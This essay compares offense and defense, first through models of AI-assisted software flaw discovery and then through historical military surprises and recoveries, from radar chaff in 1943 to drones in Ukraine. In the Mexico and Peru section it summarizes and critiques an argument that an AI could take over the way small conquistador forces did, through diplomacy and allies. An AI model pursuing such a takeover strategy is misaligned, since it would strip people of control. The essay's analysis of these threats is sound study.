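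Lohn and Jackson are less hopeful about the time this would take. In the studies they used, the rate of discovery falls in proportion to 1/t^α, where *t* is search time. If α is above 1, the total number of discoveries levels off. For simple automated tools that feed a program random variations of its usual input, α was between 2 and 4, and the tools stopped finding much after a few months. For human researchers competing for rewards, α was about 0.4. At that rate, ten years of searching turns up about four times as many flaws as one year, and the total shows no sign of levelling off.

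The number of flaws is finite, so even the human curve must flatten eventually. But when a defender's tool stops finding flaws, the software may still contain many that the tool can't detect. Stronger AI models do find more, as OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported after one run found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

New code also adds flaws. Suppose both sides have reached *p* = 0.99 on the original 100 flaws, and then a new release adds 50 more. Neither side has searched the new code, so both start from zero on those 50. If they progress at the same rate as before, the number of usable new flaws will rise to 12 or 13 before it falls. A program with frequent large releases could be near that peak most of the time.

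Repairs can have the same effect. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading AI models patch six serious flaws. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's other behavior. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, with flaws increasing faster than anyone's ability to find them.

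Some newer models include a steady flow of flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats unpatched flaws as a queue. When AI makes everything four times as fast, the length of the queue doesn't change, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If everything except the defenders speeds up, successful exploits rise to 13.23.

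The first of these results depends heavily on assuming that flaws also arrive four times as fast. Attackers still exploit the same share of them, about 41%. If attackers and defenders both sped up but new flaws kept arriving at the original rate, defenders in this model could patch twice as many flaws as arrived, and exploits would fall steeply.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more alarming example. Each unpatched flaw attracts a growing crowd of attackers. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if that crowd grows more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than they clear the backlog of patches. Initially, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders find flaws at 0.25 and clear the backlog at 0.20, and attackers exploit each flaw an average of 34 times before it is patched. Then AI doubles the rate at which attackers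 arrive and the rates at which defenders find and patch flaws. The crowd now grows at 0.55, but defenders find flaws at only 0.50, so the average is no longer finite.

But the example doesn't change the rate at which attackers finish and leave. If that rate also doubles, the same formula gives about seven exploits per flaw, far fewer than 34. So saying that both sides become twice as good is too vague to show who benefits.

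Equal skill is itself a convenient assumption. If the attacker finds 90 of 100 flaws and the defender independently finds half of the 100, the attacker has about 45 usable flaws. If the defender finds only a tenth, the attacker has about 81.

### How long the dangerous middle lasts

Between *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.9, the attacker has at least nine usable flaws and about 20 on average, even if everyone installs every patch. The model's curve measures effort, not time, so it doesn't show how long this lasts. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that each conflict in their general model has only one round, in which both sides apply all their investments at once.

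If *p* rises by 0.1 a month, the two sides cross this stretch in eight months, and if it rises by 0.1 a year, they take eight years. The curve is the same in both cases, but a company that can survive eight months of frequent break-ins may not survive eight years. Progress can also stall in the middle, for example if maintainers run out of money or new code arrives as fast as they can check it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), their article for a wider audience, Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves worried that automated search tools might benefit attackers most before defenders could find every flaw. But the two sides don't have to increase their effort at the same pace. If defenders find 90% of the flaws before attackers start looking, and everyone installs the patches, attackers will never have more than about ten usable flaws, however hard they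 search.

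## How quickly have armies recovered from new weapons?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve measures effort, but wars have dates, so we can also measure how long armies took to recover. In *On Flexibility* (English edition, 2011), Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer who commanded a tank brigade and later headed his army's doctrine department, compared seven wartime surprises. Some were cases of *technological surprise*, the first use in war of a weapon or method that the other side has not prepared for. Others involved familiar weapons but a new way of fighting. Finkel argues that armies can't reliably predict what will surprise them, so they should build forces that recover quickly.

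Marcus (2014), reviewing Finkel's book *On Flexibility* under the same title, describes how Finkel grades an army's recovery. The best result is a full recovery that also creates a new problem for the attacker. Next comes neutralizing the damage, then only reducing it, and an army that can't reduce it has failed. Marcus counts four successes and three failures, though Finkel calls two of the three failures slow recoveries.

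Finkel picked the seven cases to contrast flexible armies with inflexible ones, so the four successes can't be read as a success rate. All four come from two armed forces, Germany's in the Second World War and Israel's in 1973. Even in a random sample of seven from every surprise in history, four successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The cases are much more useful for finding out which parts of recovery took the most time.

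Six of the seven cases are listed below. In the seventh, France was defeated in 1940 before its army found an effective response. Many of the dates are approximate because armies seldom adopt a tactic on a single day, and most of the losses had several causes.

| Surprise | First harmful use | First answer that worked | Wide use | Losses meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British chaff against German radar | July 1943 | Fighters hunting by eye, within a month | New radar, early 1944 | About 42,000 dead in Hamburg |
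| Soviet T-34 tank against Germany | June 1941 | Heavy guns already in service, within days or weeks | Better tanks and guns, from mid-1942 | Nearly 3,000 German tanks by the end of 1941 |
| Egyptian Sagger missiles against Israeli tanks | October 1973 | New tank tactics, within days | Within about a week | About 180 of 290 tanks in Sinai by the first morning |
| Arab anti-aircraft missiles against Israel | October 1973 | Partial workarounds, within days | Full answer shown in 1982 | About 100 aircraft in under three weeks |
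| German armor and anti-tank tactics against Britain | Spring 1941 | August 1942 | Autumn 1942 | Hundreds of tanks, and over 30,000 prisoners at Tobruk |
| Afghan guerrillas against the Soviet Union | Early 1980 | Helicopter raids and ambushes, by the mid-1980s | Never fully | About 15,000 Soviet dead by 1989 |

### Strips of foil over Hamburg

In early 1943, Germany's night defense relied on boxes of airspace along the routes to its cities. In each box, a ground radar tracked one bomber while a controller guided a fighter toward it, until the fighter's own small radar could detect the bomber. Many anti-aircraft guns also depended on radar.

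Radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. A strip of aluminum foil cut to suit the wavelength gives a strong echo for its size, so a falling cloud of strips can look like a fleet of bombers. The British called the strips Window, now known as chaff. *Military Adaptation in War* (Murray, 2009) reports that German ground and airborne sets used the same wavelength, so one length of foil could jam them all.

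British scientists had worked this out by early 1942, but their commanders held the foil back for about 18 months for fear that Germany would copy it. German researchers had also discovered the trick, and Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, had stopped their work for much the same reason. This fits Tabarrok's idea that people who attack must also defend, though here the fear of being copied delayed the weapon's use without producing a defense.

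Britain sent 791 bombers to Hamburg on the night of July 24, 1943. They dropped foil as they flew, which looked like thousands of aircraft to German controllers. Britain normally expected to lose about 50 bombers in such a raid, according to the History Learning Site, but it lost 12. Three nights later, a second raid started a firestorm that burned out the center of the city. The official death toll was 41,800.

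The advantage began to shrink almost at once. Britain lost 1.5% of the bombers it sent on the first Hamburg raid, then 2.2%, 3.5% and 4% on the next three, all within about ten days.

Germany recovered so fast because it already had part of an answer. That spring, Hajo Herrmann, a former bomber pilot, had proposed that day fighters wait over the target city and look for bombers by the light of searchlights and fires. These "Wild Boar" pilots didn't use radar to find their targets, so the foil didn't affect them. Herrmann was still testing the idea when the foil arrived, and the air force then switched nearly all its night fighters to this method.

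The results were messy. On August 17, a small British decoy force drew most of the fighters to Berlin, where German guns fired at them by mistake. The real raid struck a rocket research station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Enough fighters found the last wave there that they helped bring Britain's losses to 40 of 597 bombers, or 6.7%. Two weeks later, Britain lost 7.6% of a force sent to Berlin. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, part of an official history, records a loss of 6.3% on the next Berlin raid. Arthur Harris, who commanded the British bombers, then stopped sending them to Berlin until the nights were longer.

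Germany also lost many pilots flying Wild Boar, since flying a single-engined fighter at night with few navigation aids was dangerous even without an enemy. A better method, Tame Boar, sent larger fighters to fly within the bomber stream and shoot down one bomber after another. It worked best with a radar that foil couldn't jam. By luck, German engineers had already been developing one, the SN-2, which used a longer wavelength. They had been about to drop it because it couldn't track targets at close range.

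Delivering the SN-2 radar took far longer than inventing it. By early November 1943, factories had built 300 sets, but mechanics had fitted only 49 to aircraft, and only 12 of those were ready for use at the end of the month. Reliable sets began to arrive in January 1944. Murray blames a shortage of resources and skilled workers in the radar industry, at a time when German leaders were spending heavily on rockets to take revenge on Britain.

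The website Weapons and Warfare gives British loss rates for major raids on Germany in four periods. It prints the second as 29%, which must be a misplaced decimal point. The last column shows how many of 100 crews would still be flying after 30 raids, a normal first tour, if every raid carried the same risk.

| Period | Bombers lost per raid | Crews left after 30 raids |
|---|---|---|
| Late April to late July 1943, before chaff | 4.9% | 22 |
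| Late July to mid-August 1943 | 2.9% | 41 |
| Mid-August to December 1943 | 4.6% | 24 |
| January to March 1944 | 5.5% | 18 |

Chaff nearly doubled a crew's chance of finishing a tour, but only for about three weeks. By early 1944 the bombers were worse off than before chaff was introduced. Some former German night-fighter crews thought chaff had helped their side in the end, because it broke up a rigid system in which a few experienced crews had claimed most of the chances to attack.

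However, the loss rates also reflect factors other than chaff. Berlin is much farther from Britain than Hamburg is, so German fighters had longer to attack. In November 1943, losses fell to 3.6%, largely because the weather was so bad that German fighters sometimes couldn't take off. German crews also began fitting cannons that fired upward, so they could attack from below, where British gunners couldn't see them.

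Each countermeasure also prompted another. Britain had given its bombers a device to warn of approaching fighters, and Germany built a receiver that homed in on its signal. British operators posed as German controllers and sent fighters the wrong way, then jammed the real controllers' frequencies. Britain lost 1,128 bombers in the five-month campaign against Berlin by Murray's count, or 1,047 according to the Bomber Command Museum Archives. Harris's force could not sustain losses on either scale.

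An army can get the top score on Finkel's scale and still lose the war. Germany had recovered from chaff by the spring of 1944, but it was losing the air war. American fighters were destroying its day-fighter force, and its commanders had been sending scarce night fighters into the daylight battles.

The long British delay may have helped the attacker. After the war, Josef Kammhuber, the general who built the German night defense, judged that Britain had picked exactly the right moment. Weapons and Warfare reports that he thought German industry could probably have produced plenty of foil-resistant radars if Britain had used the foil earlier. By July 1943, the factories were fully occupied with other work. The same countermeasure can therefore take weeks or many months to deliver, depending on what else the defender's factories have to make.

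### Answers already in service

German troops met the Soviet T-34 tank within weeks of invading the Soviet Union in June 1941. This comparison counts the Soviets as the attacker, even though they were the ones invaded, because they had the new weapon. The T-34's thick, sloping armor stopped most shells from the standard German anti-tank gun.

The Germans already had guns that could destroy the T-34. Their 88 mm anti-aircraft gun had stopped heavily armored British tanks in France in 1940, and crews now used it against the T-34, along with heavy field guns. But a division had only a few such guns, if any, and they were large and hard to move, so most soldiers who faced a T-34 had no weapon that could destroy it. The attacker's lead was close to zero only if having any effective gun counts as recovery.

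The Germans took a year or more to close that gap. According to *On Flexibility*, another review of Finkel's book (Asher, 2015), they first fitted bigger guns to their existing tanks and then rushed out new ones, the Tiger and the Panther. The tanks with bigger guns reached the front in useful numbers around the middle of 1942. The Panther, the most direct response to the T-34, first fought in July 1943, and many broke down on the way to the battle.

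In the meantime, Germany advanced to the outskirts of Moscow. Many Soviet crews had barely trained on the new T-34, most of the tanks lacked radios, and the Soviet Union lost about 2,300 of them in 1941 alone. Germany could withstand a long lag because its enemy could not yet exploit the advantage, so German flexibility does not fully explain the outcome.

Israel had far less time in 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal carrying Saggers, small missiles that a soldier steered into a tank with a joystick and a trailing wire. Israeli tanks charged them with little infantry or artillery support. By the next morning, the division holding the canal had about 110 of its 290 tanks still working. Rocket launchers and other weapons probably did more of this damage than the Saggers.

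Tank crews could counter the Sagger without new equipment because it flew slowly and its operator had to steer it all the way to the target. At about 120 meters a second, it took 25 seconds to cover three kilometers. Crews posted lookouts, swerved when someone spotted a launch, and fired toward the launch point to make the operator duck or lose control. Marcus credits Israel's informal, improvising military culture for the speed with which commanders changed tactics. On October 14, the Israelis beat back a large Egyptian tank attack and destroyed more than 200 tanks.

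The anti-aircraft missiles were harder to beat. Israel's jammers had little effect on the newest of them, the Soviet-built SA-6. Roughly 100 Israeli aircraft were shot down during the war, about half of them in the first few days. Pilots changed how they attacked and reduced the heat their aircraft gave off, because some of the smaller missiles homed in on heat. Asher reports that by the end of the war the air force and the arms industry had figured out the SA-6's guidance system. Ground troops also crossed the canal and overran missile batteries, which opened a gap in the air defenses.

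Finkel reasonably counts this as a recovery, because the air force could support the army again before the war ended. But Israel first showed that it could destroy the missile batteries at will in June 1982, when it destroyed nearly all of Syria's batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in an afternoon. Recovery therefore took about two weeks if a workaround with serious drawbacks is enough, and almost nine years if the defender has to be able to destroy the threat at will.

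### Two slow recoveries

German troops in North Africa surprised the British with the way they combined weapons. They lured British tanks toward a line of hidden anti-tank guns, let the guns destroy as many as possible, and then sent in their own tanks. In June 1941, the British lost 91 tanks and the Germans lost 12 in a three-day offensive called Battleaxe. Much the same method still worked a year later, when the port of Tobruk fell.

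The British 3.7-inch anti-aircraft gun could pierce German armor and could have done much of what the German 88 did. But it was heavy and awkward to aim at ground targets, and commanders mostly kept it for shooting at aircraft. The German army had faced the same kind of problem with the T-34 and turned its anti-aircraft guns on tanks almost at once.

At Alam Halfa, at the end of August 1942, British tanks and guns finally stayed in prepared positions and let the Germans attack them. That was about 17 months after Germany's first offensive in Libya. By then the British also had better anti-tank guns, American tanks, more fuel, and intelligence from decoded German messages, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from better tactics.

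The Soviet army that entered Afghanistan in December 1979 had trained for huge tank battles in Europe. Guerrillas ambushed its convoys on mountain roads and disappeared before heavy units could respond. According to Marcus, rigid doctrine and a strict chain of command left Soviet soldiers too little freedom to adapt. Small units that arrived by helicopter or set their own ambushes did better, and the army used more of them as the war went on. But in 1986 the guerrillas began firing American Stinger missiles at the helicopters, and pilots had to change their methods again.

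The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Estimates of Afghan deaths range from about half a million to two million. The war's outcome is a poor measure of how fast the Soviet army learned, because no tactic could have made the Afghan government popular. Marcus thinks the book needed more cases of guerrilla war. One army's experience in one country is too little to show that such wars usually produce slow recoveries.

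### Four sources of a fast recovery

Finkel traces fast recoveries to an army's doctrine, its organization and technology, its command, and its rapid sharing of lessons. Doctrine should prepare an army for every kind of war, and junior officers should feel free to challenge it. An army should have more than one way to do any important job, units that combine different weapons, and equipment that can take on new roles. Commanders need to think quickly and be free to act on their own. The army needs a system for collecting lessons during the fighting. Israel's ground forces later set up a wartime center meant to send solutions to units within 24 hours.

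Germany's recovery from chaff fits much of this. Herrmann came from outside the night-fighter force and challenged its whole method, but he got permission to test his alternative, known as Wild Boar. Day fighters could operate at night, though not well, which gave the air force a second way to fight bombers. Crews who had waited for a controller's instructions began to look for bombers on their own. After an early Wild Boar night over Berlin, senior officers questioned the crews closely about what had happened.

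The same air force had very inflexible leadership. Hitler wanted revenge on British cities more than night fighters, and German factories kept building far more bombers than night fighters. The air force was also lucky that the engineers had not abandoned the SN-2 radar a few months earlier. If they had, none of Finkel's four sources of flexibility would have put a new radar in the fighters by January.

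In the same campaign, Britain failed to recognize how German fighters were attacking its bombers. That winter, a few bomber crews reported that the fighters were flying beneath them and firing upward, but the officers who debriefed them refused to believe it. British intelligence therefore remained unaware of a method that was killing crews, who kept watching the wrong part of the sky.

In North Africa, nearly every source of recovery was weak for the British. Their doctrine encouraged tanks to fight other tanks, and armor, infantry and artillery often fought with little coordination. The main British tank gun had no useful explosive shell for killing the crews of hidden guns. The anti-aircraft gun might have helped, but it was kept for use against aircraft. Officers wrote down what had gone wrong after each battle, but units drew different conclusions and commanders changed often.

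These comparisons make Finkel's account plausible but do little to test it, because anyone who already knows whether an army recovered can easily find flexibility or rigidity to explain the result. A fair test would rate the flexibility of many armies before they were surprised, then check whether the more flexible ones recovered faster.

Asher, a retired intelligence officer, objects that good knowledge of an enemy's capabilities and plans prevents far more surprises than it causes, which is surely true in general. But a warning gives a defender a head start only if someone uses it to train people or build something. Germany knew about chaff and Israel knew that Egypt had Saggers, and both were still caught unprepared.

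### A mine in the mud and the bombers of 1932

The magnetic mine, which isn't one of Finkel's cases, shows how long a defender can be stuck at an earlier stage of the lag. In September 1939, Germany began laying seabed mines that exploded when a ship's magnetism disturbed the field around them. Ordinary minesweepers worked by cutting the cables of floating mines, so they couldn't clear the new ones. In November, mines of all kinds sank 27 merchant ships, about 120,000 tons of shipping, and nearly closed the port of London.

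Britain had made magnetic mines in 1918 and understood the principle, but it didn't know what triggered the German version. On the night of November 22, a German aircraft dropped two of them in shallow water near Shoeburyness, at the mouth of the Thames. At low tide the next day, the naval officer John Ouvry and his team took one apart on the mud.

The navy then quickly introduced two countermeasures. It ran electric cables around ships to cancel their magnetism, and pairs of minesweepers towed cables that sent pulses of current through the water to set off the mines. Both were in wide use by spring 1940, about six months after the first sinkings. Working out how the mines operated had taken more than two of those months, and might have taken much longer if the aircraft had dropped its mines in deeper water.

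By contrast, radar, the main countermeasure to bombers, came before the attack. In November 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through", and that the only defense was to bomb the enemy's people faster. His forecast was sensible at the time, because bombers were nearly as fast as fighters and defenders relying on eyes and ears had only a few minutes' warning.

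In February 1935, British scientists showed that they could detect an aircraft by the radio waves it reflected. By the start of the Second World War, Britain had about 20 radar stations along its coast. The Hoover Institution attributes the success of the new defense to combining radar with a central command system. Britain had been badly outnumbered in the air in the mid-1930s, but controllers could now send its few fighters straight to the enemy instead of keeping them in the air all day. In 1940, this helped Britain inflict losses too heavy for Germany to continue large daylight raids.

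The German air force then switched to bombing at night, when coastal radar could guide a fighter close to a bomber but not close enough for the pilot to see it. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941. Fighters carrying good radar of their own became effective only toward the end of that period. Five years of preparation had given Britain a defense against daylight bombers, but its defense against night bombers lagged the attacks by about eight months.

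Taken literally, Baldwin was right for much longer. Even in early 1944, with German night defenses near their best, more than 94% of British bombers survived each raid. But Baldwin missed that a defense can work without stopping most attackers. At a loss rate of 5.5% per raid, fewer than one crew in five would finish 30 raids, and few air forces can sustain such losses for long. This only helps a defender who can survive the first 30 raids, and it would not have helped if each bomber had carried a nuclear weapon.

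### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have repeatedly had to counter new weapons. Drones cause 75–85% of casualties at the front, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. Many of these drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers by radio while watching video from an onboard camera. Jammers can block the radio link with noise, so drone makers switch to other frequencies, and the other side then builds jammers that cover those.

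According to the think tank CEPA, drone expert Samuel Bendett estimated that each side was developing new drones and drone defenses every two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko said the cycle usually took a few months and sometimes a few weeks. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes Ukrainian development work that would normally take years being done in weeks or even days. New interviews by the Australian Army Research Centre with Ukrainian soldiers, manufacturers and other experts, covering 2024 to mid-2026, also suggest rapid development.

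These are estimates by people who follow the war closely, not measurements from a dated list of weapons and countermeasures. They mostly describe how long it takes to develop something new. Getting it into wide use must usually take longer, especially along a front of more than 1,000 kilometers.

Much of the speed comes from cheap parts and software that engineers can change easily. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian control systems, built from hobbyists' designs, that can show a pilot the jamming as it happens, switch channels automatically and use several receivers in case one fails. Russian jammers were much better at making noise than at feeding drones false commands. Changes like these don't require a new factory, as the German radar of 1943 did.

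Both sides also learn from captured equipment. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) says that either side can copy hardware within weeks, though encryption protects the software. It credits Russia with being the first to use drones that receive commands and send video through a trailing fiber-optic cable. Months of progress in jamming did nothing against these drones because they have no radio link to jam, so troops have had to fall back on physical defenses such as nets over roads and shotguns.

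A short cycle doesn't necessarily help the defender. Suppose drones get through until the defender fields a better jammer, which then works until the attacker fields a better drone. If each side needs six weeks to respond, drones get through half the time. If both sides respond twice as fast, drones still get through half the time, but in shorter spells. If the defender needs 12 weeks and the attacker needs four, drones get through for 12 of every 16 weeks, or 75% of the time.

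Shortening an attacker's advantage can help prevent a breakthrough that needs several uninterrupted weeks, but it does much less to reduce steady casualties, which depend on how many drones there are and the total time they can get through. Drones have dominated the front line for years, even though each side counters the other's changes within weeks or months. Ukraine has also begun to strike Russian jamming and radar sites, which can force Russia to replace its defenses while trying to improve them.

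## When did defense come too late in war, or never?

An army can learn from a surprise only if it keeps fighting long enough to do so. Germany attacked France on May 10, 1940, and defeated it in about six weeks. The French army is the one outright failure among Finkel's seven cases. A year later Germany attacked the Soviet Union with similar methods and did even more damage, but the Soviet Union recovered and won.

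### France and the Soviet Union

France and its allies had 135 divisions against Germany's 141, nearly twice as many guns and more tanks, though far fewer aircraft. The Allies sent their best troops into Belgium, where they expected the main attack. But German tanks drove through the Ardennes, a hilly forest farther south, and crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on May 13. A week later they reached the English Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

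| | France, 1940 | Soviet Union, 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Time under attack | 43 days until the armistice | 24 weeks until the counterattack at Moscow |
| Soldiers captured | About 1.8 million | About 3.3 million by the end of the year |
| Distance to the capital | 210 km from Sedan | 1,000 km from the border at Brest |
| Reserves | Main mobile reserve already on its way to the Netherlands | About 5 million reservists within weeks |
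| German casualties | Under 200,000 | Over 800,000 by the end of the year |

The New York Review of Books puts French losses at 124,000 dead and 200,000 wounded in six weeks, though some counts of the dead are much lower. The Soviet army lost several times as many men in 1941, so it clearly didn't survive by defending itself better at the start.

Distance mattered a great deal. By mid-July 1941, under four weeks after invading the Soviet Union, the Germans had reached Smolensk, more than 600 km from the border. The same advance from Sedan would have taken them almost to Bordeaux, where the French government had fled. In the Soviet Union, it left them 370 km short of Moscow, with worn-out tanks and a long supply line.

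The Soviet Union could also replace what it lost. In August 1941 Franz Halder, chief of the German army staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Harrison (1998), an economic historian, treats population, territory and economic output as the ultimate limits on what a country can put into a war. Because the Soviet Union was so large, it also had somewhere to move its industry, and it shipped more than 1,500 large factories east by rail.

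Britain's experience supports this explanation. Its army fought in the same campaign under the same Allied plan, did not clearly do better than the French army, and left nearly all its heavy equipment in France. But about 338,000 Allied soldiers escaped by sea from Dunkirk, and German tanks couldn't follow them across the Channel.

Size alone wasn't enough, though. In the First World War, Russia had just as much room to retreat and faced a much smaller share of Germany's army, but it still collapsed in 1917. In *The USSR and total war*, Harrison says Russia's economic performance in that war was one of two good reasons to expect a quick German victory in 1941. Harrison finds it surprising that the Soviet economy didn't collapse in 1942, and uses a model of individual choices to examine how the policies of Stalin, Hitler and Roosevelt might have affected the risk of collapse.

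Stalin, Roosevelt and Hitler each gave Soviet citizens some reason to keep resisting. Stalin's police shot deserters, and Roosevelt sent food and trucks. Hitler made surrender look worse than fighting, since about two million of the Soviet soldiers captured in 1941 were dead by the following February. French leaders had a more tempting way out, because they could sign an armistice and keep a government of their own in part of the country. Most French prisoners survived the war.

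French commanders made the defeat much quicker. Their commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, had sent the army's main mobile reserve toward the Netherlands. When Winston Churchill asked on May 16 where the reserve was, Gamelin answered that there was none. The government then replaced Gamelin mid-battle, which delayed a counterattack by about two days. German planners had counted on such slowness. In their war games, the officer playing the French and British had deliberately reacted late.

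But Soviet leadership was at least as bad. *What Stalin Knew*, a CIA book review, mentions a count of 87 credible warnings of the invasion that Stalin ignored. In September he refused to let his armies leave Kyiv in time, and the Germans took more than 600,000 prisoners there by their own count. A mistake on that scale would have defeated France, but the Soviet Union had enough land and people to survive several.

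Luck helped Germany in 1940. That January, a German aircraft carrying the plan for an attack through Belgium made a forced landing on Belgian soil. The leak helped push Germany into a riskier plan; the original would have sent its forces straight into the best Allied troops. *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (Frieser, 2013), the official German history of the campaign, argues that French defeat was not preordained. Weapons and Warfare quotes Frieser describing Germany's invasion of France as an improvised success and its invasion of Russia as a planned failure.

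Depth therefore probably explains most of why one country survived and the other didn't, while command and luck explain why the French front broke so fast. The exact moment of defeat depended on politics. France still had a large navy and an army in North Africa, and some ministers wanted to keep fighting from there, but Marshal Philippe Pétain took over the government on June 16 and asked for an armistice the next day. France regained its independence four years later because other countries had kept fighting.

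The Soviet recovery succeeded only in that the state survived. Harrison's *Barbarossa* gives the official estimate of Soviet deaths in the whole war as 27–28 million, or one person in seven.

### Why surprise attacks work at first

The Soviet Union's failure to react was typical. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) studied the major surprise attacks of the mid-twentieth century and concluded that intelligence services usually give warning, but political leaders don't believe it. In a review of the book, the political scientist Meneses Ciuffardi notes that the victims nearly always knew an attack was possible. France didn't know how Germany would attack, Stalin didn't know when it would, and the United States didn't know where Japan would.

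On any given day, a government often has good reason to doubt a warning of attack. The American command in the Far East warned Washington of a North Korean attack more than 1,200 times in the year before it happened, according to O'Rourke in *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*. A government that mobilized for every warning would soon exhaust its army and its budget.

Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, lists 13 attempts to open a war by surprise in the twentieth century, and says the list is complete and all 13 achieved surprise. Attackers who expect the enemy to be ready can wait or give up, which must raise the success rate. Gat replies that it is still astonishing that every attack that went ahead achieved surprise.

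Surprise is a much poorer predictor of who wins the war. On a rough count, four of Gat's 13 attackers got what they wanted: Japan against Russia in 1904, China against India in 1962, Israel in 1967, and the Soviet Union in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Six failed, including Germany in 1941, Japan after Pearl Harbor, and Iraq against both Iran and Kuwait. The other three had mixed results. Three of the four winners won within about a month, before the victim had much chance to recover.

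Wirtz explains this pattern in *Theory of Surprise*. A surprised victim hardly resists for a short time, so the attacker can do things that would normally be far beyond its strength. The attacker loses that advantage once the victim starts to resist. Surprise appeals most to weak attackers, because a strong one can wear its enemy down without gambling. The victim dismisses the plan beforehand as too reckless for anyone to try.

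The first wave of Japanese aircraft at Pearl Harbor met little resistance. By the time the second wave left, about two hours after the attack began, Japan had lost 29 aircraft. Six months later Japan tried to ambush the American fleet near Midway, but American codebreakers had read its plans, and it lost four aircraft carriers. *Transformation and Strategic Surprise* (Gray, 2005) adds that an attacker who relies on surprise often has no workable second plan, since a country able to win a long war would have less need of surprise.

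This reassures only defenders that are large, distant or well allied. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in 1990. A US-led coalition drove Iraq out seven months later, but Kuwait could not have used those months to prepare its own defense.

### Mexico and Peru

A small force can sometimes turn a brief advantage into a permanent one. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* looks at three conquerors of the early 1500s: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that an attacker, human or AI, doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later.

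The Spanish had steel, horses and a few guns, but the guns took a couple of minutes to reload, and many soldiers swapped their metal armor for Aztec quilted cloth. Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish needed this technology but owed much of their success to diplomacy. They never had to beat everyone at once, and each victory brought them allies for the next battle.

Historians such as Matthew Restall dispute the idea that a few hundred Europeans beat an empire. Mexico was a collection of mutually hostile peoples, and some of them, above all the Tlaxcalans, saw the Spanish as useful allies against the Aztecs. Kokotajlo accepts much of this and puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. With about 900 Spaniards at the final siege, that implies an army of about 45,000, and many estimates are higher. The fall of Tenochtitlan therefore looks partly like a revolt by the Aztecs' neighbors in which a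 small foreign force made the difference.

Smallpox is the other large objection. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. The disease struck the city that autumn, before Cortés returned, and killed the new emperor and much of the population. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the succession.

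Kokotajlo answers that Afonso succeeded without help from disease. Afonso's success shows that a small force can achieve a lot without an epidemic, but he captured ports, which his armed ships could reach and resupply. It doesn't show that Cortés could have taken an empire from a healthy population. The conquests are better evidence that a modest advantage can be decisive against a society already in crisis.

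The Incas found ways to fight cavalry. On November 16, 1532, at Cajamarca in the northern highlands, Pizarro's 168 men seized the emperor Atahualpa and killed thousands of his followers in an afternoon without losing a man. About a year later, Inca soldiers caught a group of horsemen on a steep slope and killed five of them. By the uprising of 1536, Inca armies were digging pits, tangling horses' legs with weighted cords and rolling boulders onto columns in narrow gorges. They destroyed several Spanish relief columns in a few months. At the fortress of Ollantaytambo, they flooded the plain so that the horses couldn't charge.

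The Incas did not use these methods widely until about three and a half years after Cajamarca. By then the Spanish held the main cities, had killed Atahualpa, and could bring in reinforcements by sea. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered fought on the Spanish side. The besiegers of Cusco, the Inca capital, were mostly farmers who eventually had to go home to plant. When an Inca general attacked Lima, on the flat coast, cavalry killed him and scattered his army. The empire fell, though a small Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

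The Mapuche of southern Chile faced the same horses and did much better. They fought with long pikes on broken ground, killed the Spanish governor in 1553, and later became expert riders. Around 1600 they destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River, and most of their land stayed independent until the 1880s. They had no emperor for the Spanish to capture and no capital to take, so a first defeat did them much less harm. Spain also had less reason to persist, because Chile had far less silver than Peru.

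### The guns of 1494

The states of Renaissance Italy had to wait decades for a defense against mobile cannon. Charles VIII of France invaded in 1494 with bronze cannon that could travel with his army and fire iron balls. Italian castles had tall, thin walls designed to keep out men with ladders, and the balls broke them near the base. One castle on the road to Naples, which had reportedly once withstood a seven-year siege, fell in eight hours.

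Defenders soon improvised. In 1500 the people of Pisa piled up a bank of earth behind a wall that French guns were knocking down, and the attackers couldn't get past it. The full solution was a new kind of fortress with low, thick walls backed by earth. Triangular bastions stuck out from the walls, so guns on each bastion could sweep the ground in front of its neighbors. Italian architects had sketched some of these ideas before 1494, but cities built such fortresses in large numbers only from the 1520s to the 1550s.

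The cost of fortifications caused much of the delay. Rome planned 18 bastions but gave up the plan in 1542, after a single one had cost 44,000 ducats. Siena spent so much on new fortifications that it could not afford enough soldiers, and it surrendered in 1555 after a long siege.

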